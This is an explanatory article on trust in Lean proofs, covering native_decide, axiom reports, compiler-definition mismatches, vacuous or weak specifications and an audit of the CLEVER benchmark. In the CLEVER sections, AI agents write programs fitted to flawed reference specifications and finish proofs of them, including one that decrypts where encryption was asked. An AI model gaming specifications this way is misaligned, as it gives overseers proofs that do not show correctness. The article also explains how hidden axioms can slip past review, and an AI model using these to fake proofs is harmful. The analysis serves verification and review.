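    withdraw balance amount + amount = balance :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h
```

`Nat.sub_add_cancel` is a library lemma about subtraction. Lean checks this proof without running `withdraw` on any inputs.

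A loop that tests every input in a range is still only a test unless a theorem connects it to the general statement. Clune (2025), in *Native decide performance on bounded forall problems*, wanted to prove that every number below 2²⁰ becomes zero when its binary digits move 20 places to the right. An `#eval` loop over all 1,048,576 numbers quickly printed "Success!". The loop did cover every case, but a reader has to inspect its code to know this, because it would also print "Success!" if its range were empty.

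Stating the claim as a theorem and having `decide` settle it with compiled code caused a stack overflow. Clune suspected that the cause was how `decide` steps through the numbers below a bound. To test this, he wrote a tactic that runs an efficient loop instead, and he reported that it proved the theorem with little delay. Another forum member replied that the procedure `decide` uses is not tail recursive, so it uses more memory with each number. Clune's tactic depends on a lemma he proved, that if the loop returns "true", the claim holds for every number below the bound. The `#eval` version had no such lemma. The tactic still runs the loop as compiled code, so the theorem relies on the compiler as well as the kernel, like theorems proved by `native_decide`.

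## What does native_decide prove, and what must be trusted?

`withdraw_100_30`, the last theorem in the `withdraw` file, states that `withdraw 100 30` equals 70, and its proof is `native_decide`. The tactics `decide` and `decide +kernel` would also prove it. The three differ in which part of Lean does the calculation, which determines what a reader has to trust.

### Three ways to settle one claim

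All three tactics start from a decidability instance, the procedure that determines whether a statement holds. For `withdraw 100 30 = 70`, this procedure compares two natural numbers. The statement cannot contain variables with unknown values, though it can cover a finite range, as `withdraw_restores_small` did.

With `decide`, Lean does the calculation twice. First the elaborator unfolds the definitions of `withdraw`, subtraction and comparison until the procedure returns an answer. If it is "false", the tactic fails with an error. If it is "true", `decide` writes a short proof term, which amounts to the claim that the procedure returns "true". The kernel then runs the procedure again to check this term. A reader therefore has to trust only the kernel and any axioms that the procedure's own proofs use.

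`decide +kernel` skips the elaborator's run. Kyle Miller explained to Moreira-Rosa (2025), in *About native_decide*, that it produces the same proof term as `decide`, and that the option only makes Lean send that term to the kernel immediately. The trusted base is therefore the same. When `decide +kernel` succeeds, it is nearly always faster. It can also succeed where `decide` gets stuck, because the kernel ignores the settings that stop the elaborator from unfolding certain definitions.

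Both tactics can fail on true statements. They simplify expressions step by step instead of running machine code, so large calculations are slow. They can also get stuck on a recursive procedure that needs a separate proof that it finishes, because evaluating the procedure would mean evaluating that proof. The kernel does arithmetic on `Nat` quickly by calling GMP, a library for large integers. But Mario Carneiro, in a discussion with Voss in *Trusting native_decide* (2025), said that the same calculations on a user's own copy of `Nat` would be extremely slow, because the kernel would work in unary, one step per unit.

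`native_decide`, which is short for `decide +native`, avoids these limits by running compiled code. Lean's documentation of the function behind it describes the central steps:

1. Lean takes the procedure's answer for this claim as a Boolean expression, one whose value is `true` or `false`.
2. It compiles the expression and runs it.
3. If the result is `true`, Lean adds an axiom stating that the expression equals `true`. Otherwise the tactic fails.
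4. The proof term derives the claim from the axiom.

The kernel checks only the last step. It confirms that the claim follows from the axiom, but it does not repeat the calculation.

| Tactic | What does the calculation? | What must a reader trust? | Does it add an axiom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decide` | The elaborator, then the kernel | The kernel | No |
| `decide +kernel` | The kernel | The kernel | No |
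| `native_decide` | Compiled code | The kernel, the compiler, the runtime and all substituted functions | Yes |

Substituted functions are in the table because the compiler does not always run the definition that the kernel sees. Authors can attach three attributes that make it run something else:

- `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function, with no proof that the two agree.
- `extern` substitutes a function from outside Lean, usually written in C.
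- `csimp` substitutes one definition for another on the basis of a theorem that they are equal.

These attributes have good uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes new definitions of "and", "or" and "not" for Boolean values, in a form that the kernel evaluates much faster. The compiler does not support this form, so the developers used `csimp` to make it use the old definitions. But any imported library can add its own substitutions, and a `native_decide` proof depends on every one that its calculation uses.

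### The axiom report before and after Lean 4.29

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, announced a change to these proofs on 3 February 2026, and it shipped in Lean 4.29.0 on 27 March. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, gave the axiom report of one theorem, `bv_axiomCheck`, in both forms. Both list the three standard axioms, but the remaining entries differ:

```lean
-- up to Lean 4.28:
--   Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler

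-- since Lean 4.29:
--   bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5
```

In the old form, the proof term contained the calculation, and the kernel called the compiler to carry it out. The axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` let the kernel use the answer. According to Lean's manual, this axiom states that if the compiler evaluates `a` to `b`, then `a` equals `b`. `Lean.trustCompiler` states only `True`, so it proves nothing, but its presence in the report showed that the compiler had been used. Lean's release notes record a fix for a bug that could leave `Lean.trustCompiler` out of the report for a theorem proved by `native_decide`.

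In the new form, the tactic runs the calculation before the kernel checks the proof, and each calculation gets its own axiom. A theorem that uses native evaluation three times can therefore depend on three extra axioms. Each axiom's name includes the theorem and the tactic, and clicking on the name in an editor leads to the line that added the axiom.

A script that rejects the old names `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` finds neither in a file built with Lean 4.29 or later, so it accepts native evaluation without a message. *Lean 4.29.0* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, warns that `Lean.trustCompiler` will no longer appear. But Lean's page on validating proofs still gives `Lean.trustCompiler` as the sign of native evaluation in its instructions and mentions the change only in the last paragraph.

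A script that permits only the three standard axioms catches both forms. Mathlib's daily check with Nanoda, an independent proof checker written in Rust, also permits a fourth axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Hanson (2026) asked about this in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, and Chris Bailey answered that two definitions in Lean's core library mention the axiom. The check still rejected `native_decide` proofs, because they also needed `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which was not on the list of permitted axioms. The names that Lean now generates are not on the list either.

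Some projects may want to permit one tactic, such as `bv_decide`, but reject general use of `native_decide`. The new axiom names make this easy if authors are honest, but a dishonest author can declare an axiom by hand under a similar name. The separate axiom for `bv_decide` that Carneiro suggested in May 2025 had the same weakness. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer who defended the tactic, pointed out that anyone could use that axiom, and Carneiro conceded that it would help with tracking but would not stop a dishonest author.

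### Why a checker without the compiler cannot confirm the answer

Independent checkers such as Nanoda recheck finished proof terms. They can confirm a proof by `decide` or `decide +kernel` because any kernel can evaluate expressions. They do not include Lean's compiler, so they could not obtain the answer to a calculation in the old form and could not accept the proof.

In the new form, a checker finds an ordinary axiom instead of a calculation. It can check everything that follows from the axiom, but it can only check the axiom itself by comparing its name with a list of permitted names. If the name is listed, the checker accepts the compiler's answer without testing it. Lean's advice is to avoid native evaluation in any proof that needs this level of checking.

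Giving a checker its own compiler would be a large project. lean4lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean, does not support `native_decide`. Carneiro, who wrote it, told Voss that support would require a formal account of the compiler's intermediate code and a proof that this code matches the term the kernel sees. The stored files also lack some of the necessary information, because Lean derives the kernel's and compiler's versions of a definition from a common form that it does not save.

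### When compiled code and definition disagree

If compiled code and the kernel compute different values for the same expression, `native_decide` can prove a statement that `decide` can refute. Any theorem then follows from the contradiction.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a way to make a few lines of Lean appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, as described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Anthropic's genuine formalization of the theorem took 13 million lines. The fault was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove through the kernel that the piece was empty and through native evaluation that it was not.

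The editor displayed the usual blue check marks beside the theorem, but the theorem's axiom report listed the three standard axioms and one more, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. A reviewer who compared the report with the standard list would have found the problem. The extra axiom's content is also suspicious, because a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about whole numbers, should not depend on cutting up a string.

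The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. About three hours after the report, Lean's developers merged a fix for a related bug that made the function read memory it had already released. They corrected the disagreement itself five days after the report. Both fixes are in Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026. A project that still builds with an older version remains exposed. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault, because it had correctly derived the theorem from a false axiom.

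Array functions had a similar fault nine months earlier. `Array.foldl` combines the entries of an array, for instance by adding them, and accepts an optional position at which to stop. cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, reported that the function's definition and its compiled code disagreed when that position was past the end of the array. For the array 1, 2, 3, the definition gave the sum 6, while the compiled code returned the starting value, 0. An `implemented_by` attribute connected the two versions without a proof that they agreed. Böving posted a fix within an hour. The next day, another forum member reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had found inputs on which the fixed function crashed. cmlsharp suggested proving that the fast versions of array functions match their definitions, at least for arrays whose size fits in a machine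 word. That would remove this source of error, but not errors in the compiler.

An author can also create a disagreement, and the axiom report may then omit the assumption behind it. The false equation mentioned earlier comes from Wieser (2025), *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*. He declared a false axiom, used it to prove that two different constants were equal, and marked this lemma with `csimp`. The compiler then substituted one constant for the other, and `native_decide` confirmed an equation that is false by definition. The report listed `Lean.ofReduceBool` but not the axiom he declared, because the lemma affected only the compiled code and was not part of the proof term.

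Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, first proposed that `csimp` should reject lemmas that depend on nonstandard axioms. Wieser preferred a warning that such a lemma is no safer than `implemented_by`. A ban would force an author who had not yet finished a `csimp` lemma to switch to `implemented_by`, which requires no proof. Morrison agreed to a warning but wanted `sorryAx` to count as a standard axiom. Wieser objected that an author could then hide a stub behind `csimp` and call the theorem free of `sorry`. Morrison replied that this mattered only for projects that allow `sorry` in their main branch. The discussion ended without a fix, and Wieser filed the problem as issue 7463 in Lean's issue tracker.

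Going by Breitner's description, the named axioms of Lean 4.29 do not record `csimp` lemmas either, since each axiom contains only a claim and its answer. But a reviewer can now read the claim, which in Wieser's example would be that a constant defined as 1 equals 2.

Reviewers of a project that uses native evaluation should therefore search its own files for all three attributes and print an axiom report for every `csimp` lemma they find. This works for code written in good faith. In May 2025, Carneiro posted a false theorem that seemed to have an ordinary proof by `bv_decide`. The axiom report listed only `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and every definition he printed looked normal. The substitution applied to only one section of the file, and the compiled result does not record how the compiler arrived at it. The evidence was still in the source, but inspecting the finished definitions did not reveal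 it. Reading all the source may be impractical in a large project written by an AI system, and the safer check is to prove the claim again without native evaluation.

### Should anyone accept these proofs?

Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, as Morrison confirmed in December 2025. In May 2025 its automatic checks did not enforce this rule, and Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, proposed a linter to do so. Miller pointed out that the linter would also have to recognise `decide +native` and a longer spelling with the same effect. Others preferred to check the axioms, which works for every spelling. Some mathematicians have a similar policy for proofs they accept from others, including, to the best of Meiburg's knowledge, Kevin Buzzard and Terence Tao (Meiburg 2025, *idea*).

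A shared library has a particular reason to be strict, because thousands of theorems build on one another and one false axiom could undermine any theorem that depends on it. Weiyi Wang told Moreira-Rosa that he would use `native_decide` in a personal project but would be more cautious as a Mathlib maintainer, because suspicion that Mathlib might be wrong spreads even if it is unfounded.

Lean's developers defend a narrower use of native evaluation. Böving argues that it is safe when the author of a decision procedure controls all the code that runs and other people supply only the data. His main example is `bv_decide`, which proves statements about Boolean values and fixed-width binary numbers. Lean (2024) introduced `bv_decide` with version 4.12.0 and named an industrial user, Amazon's LNSym project, which verifies cryptographic routines written in ARM assembly language.

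To prove a statement, `bv_decide` negates it and translates the negation into a circuit of single bits, then into a logical formula. An external program called a SAT solver searches for values that make the formula true. If it reports that there are none, it also produces a certificate. Compiled Lean code repeats the translation and checks the certificate. If the solver made a mistake, the check would fail, so users have to trust the checking code and the compiler but not the solver.

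Carneiro doubted that all of this needed compiled code. He suggested that the kernel could check small certificates, and noted that Mathlib and Batteries did not use the tactic. Böving replied that practical problems produce circuits with hundreds to millions of nodes, and that the translation relies on hash tables, which the kernel evaluates poorly. He estimated that a kernel version would help perhaps 0.1% of users. Certificates can be hundreds of megabytes or more.

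The more serious disagreement was about how much code a user has to trust. Carneiro argued that `Lean.ofReduceBool` meant trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", so the entry was useful only when it was absent. Böving answered that `bv_decide` runs only code from Lean's core library, where the set of substitutions is fixed, open to review and well tested. Both are right about the use they have in mind. Lean's own guidance makes the same distinction, describing native evaluation inside an honest tactic such as `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy but warning that general use can produce invalid proofs.

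Later events slightly weaken Böving's claim about the core library. The string and array functions were both part of it, and both had wrong compiled versions. The string fault appeared only with an astronomically large position, but the array fault appeared whenever the stopping position was even slightly past the end of the array. Review and testing had missed both faults in the code that Böving considered safest, though neither is evidence that `bv_decide` ever gave a wrong answer.

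Several people have proposed ways to make native evaluation more trustworthy. Meiburg suggested an option that would exclude `implemented_by`, which he considered a bigger problem than the size of the trusted code. Carneiro proposed a ban or a list of approved substitutions, and also tracking the axioms behind `csimp` lemmas. Mirek Olšák thought the compiler itself might be verified one day. Böving said the developers did not want this, because they would then have to repair the proofs after every change to the compiler. He considered a separate, trusted engine for native calculations more realistic.

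The question has become more pressing because AI systems use `native_decide` on their own initiative. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, GasStationManager (2025) listed Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 among the systems known to do so, mostly for small calculations in the base cases of a proof. He considered most of these uses harmless and proposed testing them by asking an AI system for a second proof of the same claim without native evaluation. His tool did this for Aristotle's solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and for a few proofs by Kimina Prover, and all the attempts eventually succeeded.

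That result suggests that AI systems often use `native_decide` for convenience, although both the sample and the calculations were small. Morrison wanted the companies behind these systems to turn the tactic off by default. This is a sensible rule for unreviewed AI-generated code, with an exception for `bv_decide` where a project needs it and a reviewer has checked where each axiom came from.

### Trust in the compiler and coverage of the statement

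`withdraw_100_30` has two weaknesses that are easy to confuse. It relies on the compiler, and it is about only one pair of inputs. Replacing `native_decide` with `decide` fixes only the reliance on the compiler, and leaves a single-input test like `withdraw_50_50`. The following theorem is the reverse case:

```lean
theorem withdraw64_le (balance amount : BitVec 64) (h : amount ≤ balance) :
    balance - amount ≤ balance := by
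  bv_decide
```

`withdraw64_le` states that withdrawing any permitted amount from any 64-bit balance never increases the balance. Its report contains an axiom from `bv_decide`, so a reader has to trust the compiler and the code that checked the certificate. If that trust is justified, the theorem rules out errors that no feasible number of tests could exclude.

A single calculation can also fully prove a theorem, provided that the compiler is correct. For example, Lean's manual uses `native_decide` to prove that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. This calculation would be a mere test only if someone presented it as evidence that the summing function works on every list.

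## How can a fully proved theorem say nothing about the program?

The stub in `withdraw_nonneg` is easy to remove, because Lean's library has a lemma, `Nat.zero_le`, that every natural number is at least zero:

```lean
theorem withdraw_nonneg (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ withdraw balance amount :=
  Nat.zero_le _

#print axioms withdraw_nonneg
-- 'withdraw_nonneg' does not depend on any axioms
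```

Lean works out from the statement which number the underscore stands for. The theorem now has a complete proof and a clean axiom report.

However, the proof never uses the definition of `withdraw`. It needs only the fact that the result is a natural number, so it works for any other function that returns one:

```lean
theorem any_function_nonneg (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) (balance amount : Nat) :
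    0 ≤ f balance amount :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

This includes `withdrawFaulty`, which lets customers keep their full balance when they withdraw more than 100, and a function that returns 9,999 for every input.

Whoever asked for `withdraw_nonneg` probably wanted to know that customers cannot overdraw their accounts. But they can, because `withdraw(30, 100)` returns −70 in Python. The Lean version returns 0, so a customer could take 100 from an account that held 30 and owe nothing. This happens because the AI system used `Nat`, which has no negative numbers and so cannot represent an overdraft. If it had used `Int`, Lean's type of integers, the statement would have been false for these inputs and the proof would have failed. The author would then have learned that the program needs a check.

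### Vacuous, weak and unsatisfiable specifications

A specification is vacuous if it holds no matter what the program does, like `withdraw_nonneg`, or if it covers only cases that cannot occur. A weak specification rules out some wrong programs but allows others. An unsatisfiable specification is one that no program can meet.

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, define the strength of a specification by comparing the outputs it allows with those the task's author intends. The postcondition is the condition that the specification places on the output for a given input. The specification is too weak if the postcondition holds for some unintended output, and too strong if it fails for some intended one. It can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. If even one input has no output that satisfies the postcondition, the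 specification is unsatisfiable, because the theorem has to hold for every input it covers.

| Specification | Which programs meet it? | Can a wrong program get a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | All of them | Yes, any wrong program |
| Weak | Correct ones and some wrong ones | Yes, some wrong programs |
| Precise, but for a different task | Only wrong ones | Yes, and correct programs cannot |
| Unsatisfiable | None | No, and neither can a correct one |

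Of these faults, only unsatisfiability always blocks the proof. The failed attempt wastes work, but it at least gives the author a reason to recheck the specification. An unsatisfiable specification becomes dangerous when another theorem assumes that it has been met. Suppose we prove that a compiler is correct if its parser meets a certain specification. If no parser can meet that specification, the same theorem holds for every compiler, including incorrect ones.

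### Statements that hold for every function

The examples from here on mostly show only a theorem's statement, which has to hold for all natural numbers `balance` and `amount`.

In `withdraw_nonneg`, the conclusion is true because of its type. A conclusion can also be `True` itself, as in the faulty translations of CompCert's theorems. The equivalent in Dafny and Verus is `ensures true`. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used AI models to translate specifications between Lean, Dafny and Verus. They had a model compare each translation with its source, partly to catch conclusions that had been replaced with `true`. When they inspected a sample by hand, they still found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. Some came from poor translation and others from incomplete specifications that people had written.

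A theorem can also have preconditions that contradict each other:

```lean
100 < amount → amount < 50 →
  withdraw balance amount = 9999
```

A proof of this statement only has to cover amounts that are both above 100 and below 50. No such amount exists, so any conclusion can be proved. In a real project the two conditions would probably be in separate definitions, with names such as `LargeWithdrawal` and `QuickWithdrawal`, so a reader would not see the contradiction in the theorem. A single impossible condition has the same effect. If an AI system translates a rule about negative amounts as `amount < 0`, the rule covers nothing, because `amount` is a natural number.

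Claims that something exists can be trivial too:

```lean
-- intended: the balance falls by the amount withdrawn
∃ d : Int, (withdraw balance amount : Int) = balance - d
```

The sign `∃` means "there is", and the annotation `: Int` makes Lean treat the result as an integer. The statement requires some difference `d` between the old balance and the new one, but any two integers have a difference. Whoever writes the proof can choose `d` to fit whatever the program returned. The statement would have to connect `d` with `amount` to exclude any programs.

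### Misplaced connectives and parentheses

Suppose that the bank has two rules: a permitted withdrawal reduces the balance by the amount, and a refused one leaves the balance as it was. An AI system might join them with `∨`, which means "or":

```lean
(amount ≤ balance → withdraw balance amount = balance - amount) ∨
(balance < amount → withdraw balance amount = balance)
```

An implication is true whenever the part before the arrow is false. For any pair of inputs, either `amount ≤ balance` or `balance < amount` is false, so at least one implication is true and the whole statement holds whatever the function does. If `∧` ("and") joined the implications instead, the statement would be false for `withdraw`, which returns 0 instead of 30 when a customer with 30 asks for 100.

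The part before an arrow acts as a guard, because it limits the cases to which the rest applies. Authors sometimes write a guard as a requirement:

```lean
amount ≤ balance → withdraw balance amount + amount = balance
amount ≤ balance ∧ withdraw balance amount + amount = balance
```

The first line is the statement of `withdraw_restores`, which Lean accepted earlier. The second line also requires every amount to be at most the balance. That is false for a balance of 50 and an amount of 80, whatever the program does, so the specification is unsatisfiable.

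The reverse mistake turns a requirement into a guard:

```lean
withdraw balance amount + amount = balance →
  withdraw balance amount ≤ balance
```

The author wanted the specification to require both properties. As written, it requires the second only when the first holds, and in those cases the second follows from arithmetic, so every function meets the specification.

One-way implications cause similar trouble for functions that return true or false. Suppose a function `canWithdraw` determines whether to allow a withdrawal, and its specification is `canWithdraw balance amount = true → amount ≤ balance`. A program that refuses every request meets this specification. The specification is weak rather than vacuous, since it excludes programs that allow overdrafts. Feng and colleagues show the same mistake in a draft specification for a function that checks whether an array is a rotated copy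 of a sorted one. The draft used `→` instead of `↔` ("if and only if"), so a program that always returned false would have met it.

Missing parentheses can weaken a specification without changing any of its symbols. Lean groups `∧` more tightly than `→`, and `→` more tightly than `↔`, much as multiplication binds more tightly than addition. This is a simplified version of CLEVER's reference specification for a function that returns the length of a string:

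```lean
len s = 0 ↔ s.isEmpty ∧
  (0 < len s → len s - 1 = len (s.drop 1))
```

The author presumably meant to require that the length is zero exactly when the string is empty, and that dropping the first character reduces the length by one. But Lean puts everything after `↔` on one side of the equivalence. For a non-empty string, `s.isEmpty` is false, so the whole right-hand side is false whatever the second line contains, and the statement requires only that the length is not zero. A function that returns 5 for every string, including the empty one, meets this specification.

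### Specifications that repeat the program

An AI system that has already written a program can easily produce a specification from it:

```lean
theorem withdraw_spec (balance amount : Nat) :
    withdraw balance amount = balance - amount := rfl
```

Only functions that return exactly the same results as `withdraw` meet this specification, so it is far from vacuous. But it gives no independent evidence that those results are right. For a balance of 30 and an amount of 100, it requires 0, which is what `withdraw` returns. The same method would produce a specification for `withdrawFaulty` in which withdrawals above 100 are free, and `rfl` would also prove that. Bursuc and colleagues point out that specifications in existing benchmarks sometimes repeat an implementation of the algorithm.

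Repetition is useful when the specification is a simple program and the real program is complicated. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that tests whether a number is prime. Its specification counts every divisor, which is slow but easy to check by reading. The program stops searching at the square root, so its proof has to show that a number above 1 with no divisor between 2 and its square root is prime, a fact the specification does not mention.

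### Assumptions hidden in a structure or type class

The false axiom `withdraw_lt` from earlier, which states that every withdrawal reduces the balance, appeared by name in the axiom report. The same claim can be a field of a type class, a Lean feature for stating that a type or function has certain properties:

```lean
class SafeBank : Prop where
  withdraw_lt : ∀ balance amount, withdraw balance amount < balance

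theorem withdraw_anything [SafeBank] : withdraw 100 30 = 9999 :=
  absurd (SafeBank.withdraw_lt 0 0) (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

The square brackets make `SafeBank` a hypothesis of the theorem. The field `withdraw_lt` is false for a balance of zero, just as the axiom was, so it proves this theorem too. The axiom report is empty because a hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement, not an axiom. A reader of the statement sees only the reassuring name `SafeBank`, whose definition may be in another file.

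A structure, which groups several values into one, can hide an assumption in the same way. An `Account` structure might contain a balance and a proof that the balance covers every possible withdrawal. No natural number is that large, so no `Account` can exist, and every theorem that begins "for every account" is vacuously true.

To use such a theorem on a real program, someone has to construct the `SafeBank` instance or the `Account`. This requires a stub or a false axiom, and the axiom report for the final result would list either one. So the danger is greatest when the general theorem is the final result and nobody applies it to an example.

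### What the CLEVER audit found

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) presented *CLEVER* as a benchmark that avoids "specifications that leak implementation logic or allow vacuous solutions". Its problems come from HumanEval, a widely used collection of short Python exercises. Each entry has an English description and a human-written reference specification that the AI system does not see at first. The system writes its own specification from the English description and tries to prove it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and tries to prove that the program meets the reference.

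For their audit, Sosso and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on every entry. The agents could search Lean's mathematical library and use Lean's error messages, and had one attempt at each task in each run. An agent that could not prove two specifications equivalent had to explain why, with an argument or a counterexample. It could report that the reference was wrong, that its own specification was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the English.

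The final verdicts combine three runs by Claude, the strongest of the three, under different instructions. An entry counted as flawed if any of these runs had found an error in the reference. The researchers inspected Claude's work before CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted the findings. The 161 entries divide as follows:

- 80 have an arguably wrong reference specification;
- 1 has a sound reference but a faulty helper function;
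- 65 have a reference that Claude matched with an equivalent specification of its own;
- 13 have a sound reference that differs from Claude's equally defensible reading;
- 2 defeated Claude, which produced no valid specification for them.

Claude also sorted the errors in the 80 references into 12 types. The first eight rows of the table are Lean-encoding pitfalls (mistakes in expressing an idea in Lean), which affect 48 references. The other four are errors about the task itself, which affect 34. Two references have both kinds. The rows add up to 85 because five references have two types of error each.

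| Type of error | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement used as a guard, or the reverse | 15 | For a remainder modulo *p*, no program passes when *p* is 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | A task that should swap upper and lower case accepts the text unchanged |
| "For all" over inputs where the condition cannot hold | 7 | A recurrence over even digits has no base case for zero, so no program passes |
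| Arithmetic on natural numbers | 4 | Negative strengths become 0, which changes the comparison |
| Default value for a position outside a list | 4 | The empty string appears to begin with "A", so no vowel count passes |
| Mismatched number types | 3 | A list must have a negative length |
| "Or" instead of "and" | 3 | A task asking for the longest string in a list accepts any string |
| Trivial existential | 2 | The first prime Fibonacci number need not be the smallest |
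| Wrong meaning | 21 | A cipher's specification describes decryption instead of encryption |
| Missing constraint | 8 | A binary number may contain digits other than 0 and 1 |
| Missing edge case | 4 | A separator for use between numbers also follows a number on its own |
| Unnecessary constraint | 2 | The tolerance is too small for an answer with two decimal places |

Claude's own specifications had different faults. Most were semantic, typically a missing constraint, and almost none were Lean-encoding pitfalls. More detailed instructions reduced the number of faulty specifications from 10 to 2 per run. If other AI systems also tend to omit constraints, reviewers should check translated specifications against each requirement in the English, because reading the file alone won't reveal a missing one.

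Several checks support the verdicts on the references. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose reports were not used to reach those verdicts, together flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 flawed entries (the 80 references and the faulty helper). CLEVER might have been in their training data, so Sosso and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff precedes the benchmark's release, on a random sample of 16 entries. It flagged the reference in 7 of the 9 flawed entries and in none of the others. The counterexamples are stronger evidence than this agreement, because anyone can check them without relying on a model's judgement.

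### Finished proofs of flawed specifications

When the agents went on to write programs and prove them correct, they encountered only about half of the flawed references. Claude reported a faulty specification in 44 of the 81 flawed entries at this stage, GPT-5.4 in 41 and Kimi in 39. They finished the proof in most of the others.

| Agent system | Programs proved against the reference | Of these, in flawed entries |
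|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 104 | 34 |
| Codex CLI | 105 | 33 |
| OpenHands | 77 | 24 |

About a third of the finished proofs were therefore in entries with an arguable fault in the specification or its helper. None of these proofs needed a stub or a new axiom. The agents could see the reference while writing the program, so they could write a program to fit it, including one that decrypts where the English description requires encryption. Some of the programs may still be correct, because a correct program also meets a weak specification, but the proofs don't show which ones are.

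Claude was most likely to complete a proof when the reference specification was weak. It completed proofs for 13 of the 17 entries whose type of error usually weakens a specification, but for only 21 of the other 64. Sosso and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they inferred each error's effect from its type instead of checking each entry. One would expect the higher rate, since a weaker specification gives a prover less to prove.

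Comparing specifications exposed more of the faults. In the two runs that both systems completed, GPT-5.4 reported the reference as faulty in 72 of the 81 flawed entries, and Kimi did so in 55. Two specifications cannot be proved equivalent if one accepts an output that the other rejects, even if both are easy to satisfy. A shared mistake does not prevent the proof, however, and three specifications by GPT-5.4 and Kimi repeated an error in the reference. The equivalence theorem in CLEVER also counts any two unsatisfiable specifications as equivalent.

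A failed proof does not always mean that the specification is faulty. One CLEVER entry asks for a program based on the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Proving the program correct would essentially require proving the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved claim that the sequence always reaches 1. Another entry depends on the open question of whether there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers. Sosso and colleagues judged these two entries and two others infeasible because of parts that the agents could not change.

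### Where two readings are defensible

In 13 entries, Claude's specification differed from a sound reference because the English description allowed both. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. The reference accepts them in any order, but Claude required the original order. Another asks for a number at which a polynomial equals zero. The reference accepts an approximate answer, while every specification the agents wrote demanded an exact one. That reading fits the English, but no Lean program can satisfy it, because the program has to return a fraction and some of the polynomials, such as *x*³ + 2, have no fraction as a root.

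Whether a reference is an error or a defensible reading is a matter of judgement. Feng and colleagues tested CLEVER's references with random outputs and flagged 18 entries, 16 of them for postconditions that were too weak. Fourteen of the 18 are also among the 80 errors listed in the later audit. Two of the others, including the one about positive numbers, are among the 13 that Sosso and colleagues considered defensible. GPT-5.4 attributed the fault to the reference in 5 of those 13. The later audit is also inconsistent about a reference for swapping the case of letters, which accepts any letter of the opposite case, so "Hello" could become "zABCD". The paper calls this reading "uncommon but defensible" in one place and lists it among the 80 errors in another.

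The measured error rate for CLEVER depended greatly on the method. Random testing flagged 18 entries, about 11%, while the comparison by agents flagged 80, about 50%. The agents could have missed errors too, since nobody proved that the remaining references match the English. Feng and colleagues also examined VERINA, another Lean benchmark, and found faults in 16 of its 189 specifications, or 8.5%.

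These figures don't measure the error rate of specifications in working software. Each CLEVER problem concerns a single short function, and people wrote the reference specifications. A specification for a compiler or a payment system has many more definitions in which a misplaced guard could go unnoticed. However, its developers may catch some errors when they use one theorem to prove another.

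## What is lost when a specification is translated?

People wrote CLEVER's reference specifications from English descriptions. AI systems also translate from sources that are already precise, such as a Python program or a Rocq theorem, but these translations can still lose meaning. The meaning of a line depends partly on the rules of the source language and on assumptions stated elsewhere. An AI system can drop these while copying the names, the comments, the order of the definitions and the shape of each formula. A reviewer who compares the two files side by side would then find a match for every line and not notice what was lost.

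### What a matching line can hide

The type `Nat` removes negative numbers, as in the `withdraw` file, and other types cause other changes. In Python, `withdraw(0.3, 0.1)` returns 0.19999999999999998, because Python stores such amounts as binary approximations. A Lean translation that uses `Rat`, the type of exact fractions, returns 1/5. A theorem that withdrawals involve no rounding would be true of the translation but not of the Python program.

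Some operations are partial, which means that they have no result for certain inputs. Python stops with an error when a program divides by zero, whereas Lean's division on natural numbers returns 0:

```lean
-- Python original:
--   def share(total, people):
--       return total // people

def share (total people : Nat) : Nat := total / people

theorem share_le (total people : Nat) :
    share total people * people ≤ total :=
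  Nat.div_mul_le_self total people
```

The theorem is that the shares never add up to more than the total. In Python, `share(100, 0)` crashes, but the theorem has no condition on `people`, so a reader could conclude that the function is safe for every input.

A fixed-width unsigned integer has a largest value, and in many languages counting past it starts again from zero. A C program that keeps balances in 8-bit unsigned variables stores 200 + 100 as 44. If the Lean translation uses `Nat`, which has no largest value, it is easy to prove that deposits never reduce the balance, although in the C program they can.

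Translators can also get widths wrong in code that does use machine integers. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 Lean repositories that AI agents and human curators translated from Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq. One repository handles bitmasks, which are rows of bits of any length. Four of its specifications involved the number of 1s in a mask and failed when that number did not fit in 64 bits. The curators' first repair compared the counts as natural numbers, but an AI auditor rejected it because it was still false for masks longer than 2⁶⁴ bits. The final version covers only masks whose counts fit in 64 bits.

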